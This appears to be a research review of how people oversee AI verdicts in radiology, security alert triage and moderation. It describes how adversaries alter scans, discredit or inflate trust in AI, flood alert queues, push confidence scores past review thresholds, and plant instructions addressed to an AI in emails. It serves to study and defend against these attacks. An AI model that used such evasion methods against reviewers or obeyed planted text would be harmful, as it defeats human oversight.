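Even the best result would be hard to use in a hospital, where altered images are presumably very rare. Before the training, the radiologist with seven years' experience recognised 71% of the altered images and wrongly suspected about 6% of the genuine ones. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, only about one in 85 of the images she suspected would be altered. She would soon have good reason to stop reporting her suspicions, and without seeded test items she might never find out which alterations she had missed.

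The study also doesn't show how often the radiologists would have caught the images that deceived the AI, because Zhou and colleagues report the two failure rates separately. On average, the radiologists failed to recognise 54% of the altered images. If that rate and the AI's 69.1% failure rate applied to the same images, between 23% and 54% of them would have deceived both, depending on the overlap. If their errors were independent, the share would be 37%.

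### Tumours added to and removed from lung scans

The radiologists in the mammogram study knew that they had to judge whether images were real. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, both before and after telling them that scans had been tampered with. The radiologists first diagnosed 80 CT scans of lungs without knowing the purpose of the experiment. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of these scans and removed them from another 30. They then told the radiologists about the tampering and asked them to find it in 20 more scans, of which five had added tumours, five had tumours removed and ten were untouched.

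| Type of tampering | Success when radiologists were unaware | Success after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 99.2% | 70% |
| Tumour removed | 95.8% | 90% |

The paper's introduction gives somewhat different figures, including 60% and 87% after the warning, but they also show that the warning helped much more against added tumours than against removed ones. It may not have helped with removals at all, because in the paper's patient-by-patient counts the radiologists already missed the removed cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) before they were warned.

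A suspicious radiologist can examine an added tumour, and one of the three noticed a recurring pattern that revealed several of them as fake. A removed tumour could have been anywhere in the lungs, and only what looks like healthy tissue remains. After the warning, the radiologists recognised a removal in 2 of 30 judgements, but they also wrongly suspected a removal in 5 of 23 judgements about untouched tissue. They had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that radiologists who are so likely to be wrong may choose not to report their suspicions.

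The comparison is an imperfect test of forewarning, because the task changed from diagnosing patients to finding fakes, and the second set was small. Radiologists who were unaware of the tampering spent about ten minutes on each scan. They said that every patient with added tumours needed follow-up, and that about a third of the added tumours needed an immediate biopsy or surgery. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was noise where a tumour had been. More experienced radiologists rated the added tumours as more dangerous, so their expertise, if anything, made the deception more effective.

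Cruder fakes were much easier to spot. When the researchers pasted pictures of real tumours into ten healthy scans, one forewarned radiologist identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

The researchers also gave the first 80 scans to a lung-cancer AI. It reported cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had tumours added and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose scans had tumours removed. The researchers scored the AI as a fourth reader and do not report showing the radiologists its output. A human check of these scans would have been nearly worthless even without any influence from the AI, because the radiologists and the AI almost always made the same mistake.

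### Synthetic X-rays

Image generators can now produce an X-ray of a patient who does not exist. Tordjman and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 images, half real and half synthetic. They first asked the radiologists to diagnose 154 X-rays and rate their quality, without revealing that ChatGPT had generated 77 of them. Seven of the 17 (41%) said unprompted that some images seemed to be AI-generated.

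That 41% is a share of radiologists, though *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* (Chingarande, 2026) reports it as the share of synthetic images they identified. With only 17 radiologists, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 18% to 67%. Awareness of the technology may matter, since *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

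Once the radiologists were told that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% correctly as real or synthetic, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On a further 110 chest X-rays, half of them from a specialised medical image generator, the radiologists averaged 70%. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better. Those who succeeded often noticed that the fakes looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones or unusually clean fractures.

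The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. For a synthetic image, an accurate diagnosis means finding the condition the image was meant to show, so a radiologist who correctly reads a fabricated fracture in an insurance claim has done what the fraudster wanted. Experience did not help, perhaps because radiologists spend years learning to find fractures rather than to question whether an image is real.

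Images from newer generators seem harder to catch. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, gave four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones. The radiologists knew they were looking for fakes but not how many there were. They recognised 45% of the synthetic images and called 7.6% of the real ones fake. They recognised only 34% of the synthetic images that the generator had made from a real X-ray of a healthy person.

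The proportion of fakes probably affected these results. Synthetic images made up 80% of the set, but the radiologists labeled only about 38% of the images synthetic, presumably because they expected most X-rays to be real. In a hospital, that expectation would be even stronger and nearly always correct.

For each radiologist, Wang and colleagues then took the missed fakes that were based on a real X-ray and showed each one beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists correctly picked the synthetic image 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other. Guessing would score 50% on this easier question, so the rise from 34% exaggerates the benefit of the comparison. A radiologist at work rarely has a matching real image, but Zhou and colleagues point out that she may have the patient's earlier scans and medical history, which could expose an image of a different person.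 These records would be less useful against a small change to the patient's own scan.

### A deceptive image with a verdict beside it

None of these experiments shows what happens when a radiologist sees an altered image together with an AI's verdict on it. Experiments on reliance have instead paired genuine images with wrong verdicts. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one in which researchers falsified some of an AI's output. Radiologists who saw the falsified output before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%).

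| Experiment | What the researchers falsified | What radiologists decided | AI verdict shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Image | Real or altered | No |
| Mirsky and colleagues, before the warning | Image | Diagnosis | No |
| Mirsky and colleagues, after the warning | Image | Real or altered | No |
| Tordjman and colleagues, before the disclosure | Image | Diagnosis | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Image | Real or synthetic | No |
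| AuntMinnieEurope | AI output | Diagnosis | Yes |

In an earlier pilot, reported in HealthExec's *AI could alter images, trick radiologists into misdiagnosing cancer patients*, three radiologists combined two of these tasks, rating mammograms for suspicious findings and for signs of alteration. At the lower of two resolutions, the alterations did not make them worse at reading the images. This result still doesn't show how a displayed AI verdict would affect their judgment.

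If an added tumour fools the AI too, the radiologist may take the AI's "malignant" verdict as confirmation of what she sees and stop looking for anything odd. If the AI is not fooled, its disagreement could alert her, or she could dismiss it as one of the AI's usual errors. The existing experiments don't show how often each would happen.

Reviewers may miss even inputs that mislead only the AI, which a human check should be best at catching. Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to catch these easily because the wrong verdict does not match the visible image. But in the mammography experiment on automation bias, wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists even though they did not match the images either. A reviewer's errors may therefore stop being independent of the AI's once the reviewer reads its verdict.

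Fan and colleagues found that few studies of attacks consider people at all. Studies of altered medical images usually measure only whether people can spot a fake. Zhou and colleagues reasonably assume that a radiologist who recognises a fake will distrust any diagnosis based on it. When she does not recognise the fake, the important question is whether the AI's verdict makes her more or less likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect on diagnosis to future work.

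### Checking where an image came from

Software can look for signs of tampering that radiologists miss. The detector in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) outperformed human experts on several types of medical image. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used a collection of realistic edits covering 19 conditions to build a detector that also gives its evidence for calling an image forged. But a detector may do worse on fakes from an unfamiliar source. In *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, Hall (2026) reports that GPT-4o was 85% accurate on X-rays it had generated itself and 76% accurate on those from the specialised generator. A detector's output is also an AI verdict, which the radiologist may trust too much or too little.

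A provenance check can detect an altered image regardless of how convincing it looks. The scanner computes a short digital fingerprint of each image file and signs it with a secret key. When a radiologist opens the image, the viewing software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. It detects the removal of a tumour, which the forewarned radiologists almost never recognised, as well as it detects the addition of one.

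Mirsky and colleagues say the best way to detect their attack is for the scanner to digitally sign each scan. In a security test at a working hospital, they intercepted and altered scans on the internal network after the scanner had produced them, a change that a signature would have exposed. In 2019 the standard file format for medical images already supported signatures, and some suppliers offered the feature, but the researchers had not seen a hospital use it. They add that signatures protect scans only if the viewing software verifies them.

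RSNA's press release on the synthetic X-rays also recommends invisible watermarks and signatures linked to the technologist who takes the image. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image itself, and tampering can damage it in a way that software detects. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used watermarks, possibly because the added noise could interfere with diagnosis. Wang and colleagues also propose logging every transfer so that investigators can trace where an image has been.

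These measures shift the work from radiologists to hospitals, as Chingarande recommends. He acknowledges that nobody knows how common fake images are, but argues that telling clinicians to be more careful will not help them catch fakes they cannot see. A hospital would still have to decide what to do with images that fail the signature check. Older scans and images from other clinics may have no signature, and harmless processing such as cropping or compression can break one. If most failures had harmless causes, staff would soon learn to ignore the warning.

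A signature also proves only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. It does not show whether someone tampered with the scanner or scanned the wrong patient. Signatures are most useful when an honest source produces an item and an attacker later alters it, as with a hospital scan. In email and content moderation, the attacker is often the source. A phisher can send a correctly signed email from an account he controls, and a propagandist can post an authentic photograph with a false caption. The analyst or moderator must then judge the item's content without an unaltered original for comparison.

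## How can an adversary exploit the way trust rises and falls?

A reviewer usually trusts an AI more after seeing it get things right and less after seeing it make mistakes. An adversary can exploit both changes. If the AI misses his attacks, he wants her to trust it and accept the wrong "benign" verdict. If the AI catches them, he wants her to think it unreliable and dismiss its warnings. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an adversary who pursues the second aim by feeding a system inputs it handles badly until its users lose confidence in it. The organisation then wastes time and money on repairs and on doing the AI's work by hand.

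The two aims require different inputs. A reviewer is most likely to accept a wrong verdict on an item she cannot judge for herself, but she loses trust most readily when the AI is wrong about an item she finds easy, because she can see the mistake. She will overrule the AI on the easy item, so the adversary benefits only later, when her lost trust leads her to overrule a correct verdict.

### Discrediting a good system

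In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks on easy items damage trust more. Each of 225 online workers sorted 26 photographs of birds into nine kinds, such as sparrow and gull, with help from an AI that was 96% accurate. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. The researchers had slightly altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the AI named the wrong bird. They chose these five at random for some participants. For others, they chose photographs that people were likely to be sure about, a prediction based on how much 179 people in a pilot study had agreed with one another. The last ten photographs were unaltered, and the AI was right about all of them.

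People who had seen the AI fail on easy birds relied on it less in the last ten photographs than people who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031 for the reliance fraction). The AI was right on all ten, so each verdict they rejected was a mistake. Their stated trust was also lower, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). The switch fraction did not differ significantly.

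This is weak support for the idea that an adversary should pick easy items. The choice of photographs explained only about 2% of the variation in reliance, and with three outcomes tested, a p-value of 0.031 would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The result for switching is also a problem, because if the two groups switched equally often, the difference in reliance came from their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's.

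The experiment had no group without attacks, so it cannot show how much the five errors reduced trust, only whether their placement mattered. Half of the first 16 birds were easy, so random attacks would have hit two or three easy ones on average, compared with nearly all five in the other condition. People may have lost more trust in that condition simply because they noticed more mistakes. That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, an adversary could still get the same effect with fewer attacks by making each one conspicuous.

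Lu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who estimates a person's trust by watching whether she accepts each verdict, and attacks only when the expected loss of reliance justifies the resources needed. When attacks required a moderate amount of resources, he did better than attackers who attacked at random, attacked every easy item, or attacked every item. The people were simulated too, though one version drew on behaviour from the bird experiment. The attacker's advantage depended on seeing each person's decisions, so an organisation has reason to treat its record of overrides as sensitive, although it cannot hide every decision because users can see whether their posts are still up.

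If attackers find a weakness, the organisation can limit the loss of trust by telling reviewers which kind of item the AI is getting wrong. In Lee and See's terms, this would make their distrust more specific. A moderator who knows that the AI is currently flagging harmless song lyrics can ignore those flags without discounting its warnings about threats. None of these studies tested such a notice.

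### Making a wrong answer persuasive

An adversary with the opposite aim can try to control the explanation that accompanies a verdict. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model was instructed to write persuasive explanations for the wrong answers, and the researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants, recruited from a US university and online, rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. They also said whether their rating was based on the explanation, their own knowledge or their trust in AI.

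About 65% of the ratings rested on the explanation, for right and wrong answers alike.

| Ratings | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.38 | 4.75 |
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
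| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 |

Fan and colleagues conclude from the ratings based on explanations that people trust persuasive wrong answers almost as much as right ones. But this comparison leaves out many low ratings from people who recognised the error, because they tend to say they relied on their own knowledge. Across all ratings, people trusted wrong answers 0.37 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

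Among ratings based on the explanation, people trusted wrong answers 0.06 points less than correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.282). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 points more trust in wrong answers to 0.17 points less, so trust was close to equal. The experiment does not show that the persuasive wording was the reason. Every wrong answer came with an explanation written to defend it, so the results cannot show how much people would have trusted the same answer without one. In the experiment on company reports, people accepted many wrong figures that had no explanation at all.

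The AI was also wrong three times out of four, far more often than any system an organisation would keep. This may have lowered people's trust in its right answers, which they rated only a little above the midpoint of the scale. Participants reported their trust without having to act on it, so someone who rated an answer 4.5 out of 7 might accept it or might look it up first.

The differences between kinds of question are more informative, because every kind included both right and wrong answers. People trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more than right ones on hard questions. Prior knowledge also helped people resist wrong answers, but they relied on it for only about a fifth of their ratings of those answers. Wrong answers were most persuasive in medicine and business, though the participants were not recruited as professionals in those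 fields, and a doctor might well have rejected the medical ones.

Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone generally earned the most trust. The paper's ranking of particular combinations of style and evidence is less reliable. The ten least persuasive combinations all used equations or proofs, which appeared only in mathematics and logic questions, where people were better at rejecting wrong answers anyway. People who strongly trusted AI at the start distinguished best between right and wrong answers, rating them 5.78 and 4.60 on average, although Fan and colleagues list them among the most vulnerable.

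As a defence, the researchers suggest software that checks each figure and citation in an explanation and labels it as verified or unverifiable. An invented reference would then be much less convincing. The researchers have not tested the idea.

An attacker can influence an AI's explanations without access to the system, because anyone who writes an email or post that the AI reads supplies part of its input. The text may address the AI directly, for example by telling it how to classify the message. Fan and colleagues list this kind of manipulation among the ways to tamper with an explanation. The US standards agency NIST describes a related attack, in which someone puts false information into a web page or document that an AI later reads. If the manipulation works, both the verdict and the explanation are compromised, and reading the explanation more carefully may not help. The reviewer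 needs evidence that has not passed through the AI, such as the original message or the server logs. Text that addresses an AI is also suspicious, because people rarely have a reason to include it in ordinary correspondence.

### The timing of an attack

The same three researchers had earlier modelled when an attacker should strike, in *Position* (2025). The model is a simulation, so its results follow from its assumptions and are not findings about people. Fan and colleagues gave a simulated reviewer a reliance score that changes after every item:

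New reliance = 0.8 × previous reliance + 0.2 × score for the AI's latest performance

The reviewer starts with a reliance of 0.8. She accepts the AI's verdict if her reliance is at least 0.7 and otherwise uses her own judgement. In one version of the simulation, the AI scores 0.7 on an ordinary item and 0.3 on an attacked one. A single attack at the start lowers her reliance to 0.70 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), which is just enough for her to keep accepting verdicts. A second attack immediately afterwards lowers it to 0.62, so she switches to her own judgement.

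Over ten items, two attacks did more damage than any larger number, because further attacks made the reviewer rely on her own judgement again. The two attacks did the most damage when one came at the beginning and one at the end, and the least when they came in a row. But the first attack leaves her trust exactly at the threshold in this version, so slightly different numbers could change the best timing.

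The paper also compares a single attack on the first item with a single attack on the last. Suppose that the attacked item always produces an error, and that one failure ends the reviewer's trust for the rest of the session. Over ten items:

Expected errors after an attack on the first item = 1 + 9 × reviewer's error rate

Expected errors with an attack on the last item = 1 + 9 × AI's error rate

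In the simulation, the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and the AI 20%, so losing trust in the AI makes the reviewer more accurate. The early attack therefore produces 1.9 errors and the late one 2.8. The early attack does more damage when the AI is much more accurate than its reviewer. With the error rates from Microsoft's hard diagnostic cases, 64% for physicians and 17% for the AI, the early attack would produce 6.8 errors and the late one 2.5. An attacker therefore gains more from discrediting an AI as it improves relative to its reviewers.

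The simulation also assumes that attacks never deceive the reviewer herself and that her errors are independent of the AI's. The altered scans and the correlated errors in the previous section contradict both assumptions.

It is also unclear whether trust changes this quickly. In the experiment on persuasive explanations, people rated their trust in a right answer at 4.75 whether the previous answer had been right or wrong. Their trust fell by about 0.2 points over the whole session. They only read and rated the answers, so an error they didn't notice gave them no reason to trust the AI less.

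In the same experiment, ratings fell much more steeply after repeated detections, from 4.1 after one detected attack to nearly 2 after ten in a row, but this is probably because of how the researchers counted detections. They counted an attack as detected when the participant rated it 1 to 3, so the participants with long streaks were those who gave low ratings to nearly everything. Their next rating would probably have been low anyway.

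### Flooding the queue

An adversary can also exploit the reviewer's circumstances without tampering with the AI model, for example by overloading her. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers who send an AI system junk data that increases its detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing them. The entry also covers attackers who flood AI agents with minor events that require human approval. It does not measure how often attackers use the technique or how well it works.

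An adversary can make a team miss more real attacks by triggering extra alerts, even if the AI is as accurate on real attacks as before and the analysts trust it just as much. Suppose a team has time to examine 800 of the 1,000 alerts it receives each day and cannot tell in advance which ones matter. It will examine about 80% of the real attacks. If an adversary triggers another 1,000 alerts that look equally serious, the team will examine only about 40%.

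Many security teams already receive more alerts than they can read. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded between 2018 and 2022 at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Its security team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though software handled some of them automatically from 2020. Very few were associated with successful attacks, while 49% were harmless events that correctly matched a rule and at least 27% came from failed attacks. The failed attacks were presumably not meant to distract anyone, but a deliberate flood of alerts could be hard to tell from this background.

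A flood of false alarms may also reduce trust, as Parasuraman and Riley's account of disuse suggests. The evidence for this is uncertain, since Layman and Roden found that when 86% of alarms were false, there was no significant drop in the share of real attacks that people escalated.

Grouping similar alerts would make flooding less effective. In one break-in at the Illinois centre, a single compromised server set off 1,069 alerts of the same type, which an analyst could have handled as one event. Yang and colleagues found that rare or unusual patterns of alerts can help isolate true attacks, and such patterns should stand out from a repetitive flood. But four of the 11 successful attacks during the period were undetectable from the network alerts, so even a team that read every alert would have needed other evidence to find them.

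### Keeping attacks rare

People get worse at finding something when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this by having each participant handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and the attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

The more attacks an automated filter removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". The emails that a good filter passes can contain a far smaller share of attacks than the emails in this experiment. In the earlier made-up example of 10,000 emails, well under 1% of those with a "benign" verdict were malicious, even after the attackers adapted.

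Some of the decline may be a reasonable adjustment, like that of the radiologists who seemed to want stronger evidence when cancer was rare. But rarity may also make people worse at telling attacks from harmless messages. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) found signs of this in one of three experiments. The evidence is limited because participants detected phishing at close to chance levels throughout, which left little room to measure a further drop.

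A 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden describe, suggests that rarity also affects what people learn. Participants practised on simulated security alarms, of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, and then judged a new set in which 32% were real. Those who had practised with more threats caught more of the real threats in the new set and mistook fewer false alarms for threats, so they were better at recognising threats and not just more suspicious.

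An adversary can exploit the prevalence effect by attacking rarely, so that reviewers get little practice and hardly expect to find anything. Flooding reviewers with harmless items has a similar effect, because it lowers the share of real attacks even if their number stays the same. Reminders may offset some of this. Sarno (2020), in *Does One Bad Phish Spoil the Whole Email Load?*, found that phishing tips embedded in the task can improve detection.

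### Hurrying the reviewer

A reviewer with little time can check less of the evidence behind a verdict. Fan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that people under tight deadlines tend to follow the AI, whereas people with more time can verify its suggestions and make more accurate decisions. An adversary can create time pressure by flooding the queue, striking when staff are already busy, or writing a message that demands an immediate response.

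People's ability to detect phishing can "plummet" when they are doing several things at once, a researcher on a study of the effect told Binghamton University. Messages that threatened a loss were the hardest to detect. Brief reminders helped, and the university recommends adapting them to the type of phishing. In the study, people judged the messages themselves, so it does not show how they would treat an AI's verdict under the same pressure.

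If haste makes reviewers follow the AI, hurrying them helps an attacker only when the AI is wrong. A hurried analyst will probably accept a mistaken "benign" verdict, but also a correct "malicious" one. An attacker whose emails the AI usually catches therefore gains little by hurrying her unless he has already weakened her trust in its warnings.

An organisation can reduce the pressure by letting reviewers put an item on hold without penalty. A suspicious payment request can usually wait an hour, and a demand for immediate payment is a reason to check it. Reviewers in emergency triage seldom have that option, because a delay can harm the patient.

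## Do confidence scores and explanations tell a reviewer when to doubt?

In experiments, people follow an AI more when it sounds certain or gives reasons, often even when it is wrong. Explanations seem most useful when they let the reviewer quickly check the verdict against evidence, although the support for this is mostly indirect. The AI errors in these experiments were ordinary mistakes or ones researchers arranged, and none came from a real attack.

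### Confident and hesitant advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study averaged about 26% correct.

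On eight puzzles, the AI's advice was labelled high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The advice on the remaining five was labelled medium confidence.

The table compares harmful responses to the advice with helpful ones. A ratio above 1 means that the harmful response was more common.

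| Confidence shown | Wrong advice: giving up a right answer, relative to keeping it | Right advice: staying wrong, relative to correcting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Participants who started with the right answer gave it up roughly a third of the time when the wrong advice was confident, and about one time in eight when it was hesitant. Those who started with a wrong answer stayed wrong about four times in five when the right advice was hesitant, and a little over a third of the time when it was confident. Underconfidence led to many errors here partly because most participants started with a wrong answer. A skilled reviewer, who is usually right on her own, has more to lose from confident wrong advice.

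The experiment shows that people follow the label, but it probably exaggerates how much calibration can help. Fregosi and colleagues counted every confident error as miscalibration, so the labels on their "calibrated" puzzles were never misleading. No real system can achieve this, because even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in ten of the verdicts it scores at 90%. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and differences between the puzzles may explain some of the results, such as the small effect of wrong advice at medium confidence.

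Participants' ratings would be a poor guide to which scores to show. On a four-point scale, they rated confident advice more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 versus 1.87), but whether the label fitted the advice made little difference to their ratings (2.21 versus 2.09). A supplier that relied on such ratings would have a reason to make its AI sound more certain.

An older experiment, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), examined what happens after people discover confident errors. For each of 60 questions, participants judged whether a simulated AI had answered correctly, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the right answer. The questions had fictional premises, so participants had little besides the AI's confidence score to go on. One group saw well-calibrated scores throughout. Another saw ten calibrated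 answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more calibrated ones.

The five confident errors lowered people's bets for the rest of the session. This group bet an average of 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it, compared with 6.6 and 6.8 cents in the group without the errors. Their judgement of when the AI was right partly recovered, from 86% to 90%, compared with 92% in the other group. They had mostly relearned how to read the score but still bet less on it. Five correct answers with very low confidence reduced later earnings almost as much as the confident errors did.

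### Raising the score on a wrong verdict

An attacker who can make an AI wrong can often make it confident too, because the verdict and the score come from the same calculation. Many classifiers add up the evidence in an item to get a number, *z*, and convert it into a probability:

Probability that the item is malicious = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The verdict is "malicious" if *z* is above 0. Suppose a phishing email starts at *z* = 2, which gives an 88% chance that it is malicious. The attacker rewords it until *z* falls to −0.5, and the filter now calls it benign with 62% confidence. A reviewer who checks every verdict below 80% confidence will still open it. If the attacker keeps rewording until *z* reaches −3, the filter calls the email benign with 95% confidence and the reviewer won't open it. The attacker can measure his progress if he has a copy of the filter or can see its scores, so an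 organisation has good reason to hide the scores from senders.

The score then leads the reviewer to spend her time on ordinary doubtful emails instead of the attacker's. If she does open his email, the high score may still make her check it less carefully, as happened to the fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o.

The attacker may not need to change the verdict to succeed. If he can only lower *z* from 2 to 0.2, the filter still classifies the email as malicious, but with 55% confidence instead of 88%. People in the puzzle experiment usually failed to benefit from correct advice when it was hesitant, so the lower confidence could give the reviewer a reason to overrule the AI.

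According to Fregosi and colleagues, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence can make people more accurate, because people often misread probabilities. This could help reviewers who ignore good advice, but it would be dangerous under attack, since it would also exaggerate the AI's confidence in verdicts the attacker had manipulated.

### Confidence and the cost of a mistake

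Even an accurate score doesn't settle whether an analyst should close an alert, because a missed attack usually costs much more than a false alarm. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose that security tools combine the score with these costs and recommend a decision. Passing an alert on for investigation is worthwhile if:

Probability of an attack ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

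If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, an alert is worth investigating when its chance of being an attack is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. An alert that is 88% likely to be harmless has a 12% chance of being an attack, so it is worth investigating, though an analyst who saw "benign, 88%" might well close it.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated three ways of using the scores of two classifiers on a public set of network traffic.

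| Alerts passed on for investigation | Simpler classifier: attacks missed | False alarms | More complex classifier: attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score of 50% or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Original score of 70% or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Recalibrated score of 9% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

No analysts took part in the simulation. The 70% rule rests on the assumption that people who see an uncorrected score want to be fairly sure before they act. The simulation shows that a lower threshold catches more attacks, which is almost bound to be true. It does not test whether analysts would follow the recommendation, and the researchers leave a planned study of 40 people to future work.

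Recalibration probably accounts for some of the improvement. With the simpler classifier, about three quarters of the extra alerts that the 9% rule passed on were real attacks, so their original scores, all below 50%, were clearly much too low. The simulation did not include recalibrated scores with a 50% threshold, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from better scores and how much from the lower threshold.

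A lower threshold would also make evasion harder. In the email example, the attacker would have to push *z* below −2.3, instead of just below 0, to avoid investigation. But a lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and there could be a great many on a real network, where attacks are rare.

### Four ways to explain an alert

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) ran a small experiment on explanations with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students who had a background in IT security. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation, four alerts for each of four styles of explanation.

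| What came with the recommendation | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| A change that would alter the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The third kind of explanation is a counterfactual, such as "the alert would have a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats." This gives the analyst a specific fact to check, and some of the displays let her change the facts and see how the recommendation shifted. Participants found counterfactuals the most tiring. They read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted those reasons uncritically.

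The results are only a rough guide, since each percentage rests on 96 judgements. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any explanation was better than none. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong recommendations, so people may have scored higher with some explanations only because they followed a mostly correct AI more often.

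Analysts want explanations. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That preference is reasonable if the evidence lets them catch the additional errors. If it only makes the output more convincing, they would accept lower accuracy without getting better at catching errors, and an attacker who can plant plausible evidence would benefit.

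### More agreement without more accuracy

Written reasons increased reviewers' agreement with an AI but did not improve their decisions in a field experiment. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 proposals. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of them were experts and the proposals came from a competition on fairness in global health. Some screeners worked alone, some saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its reasons.

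In a study of 3,002 decisions about proposals, people who saw the AI's reasons followed its recommendations more than people who saw only the recommendations, especially when it advised rejection, but their decisions were no better. In the 2025 version of the study, both groups did better than people working without AI. A later version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, concludes that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The reasons led people to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have kept, and the researchers think people read the text instead of checking for themselves.

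The two versions report conflicting results, so it is uncertain whether the explanations wiped out the whole benefit of the AI. In both versions, people who saw explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw a bare recommendation, but were no more accurate. The expert panel is also only a partial standard, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. The extra rejections are still a security concern because a rejected proposal, like a closed alert, is usually not reviewed again.

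*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with much the same result. The researchers asked 320 people online to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutrally worded explanation than with none. Much of that increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly.

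Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further, and some used exaggerated language that people may have distrusted. An attacker who wants the AI's explanation to convince a reviewer might therefore do best to keep it plain. In the earlier experiment on persuasive wrong answers, people also generally trusted a neutral tone more.

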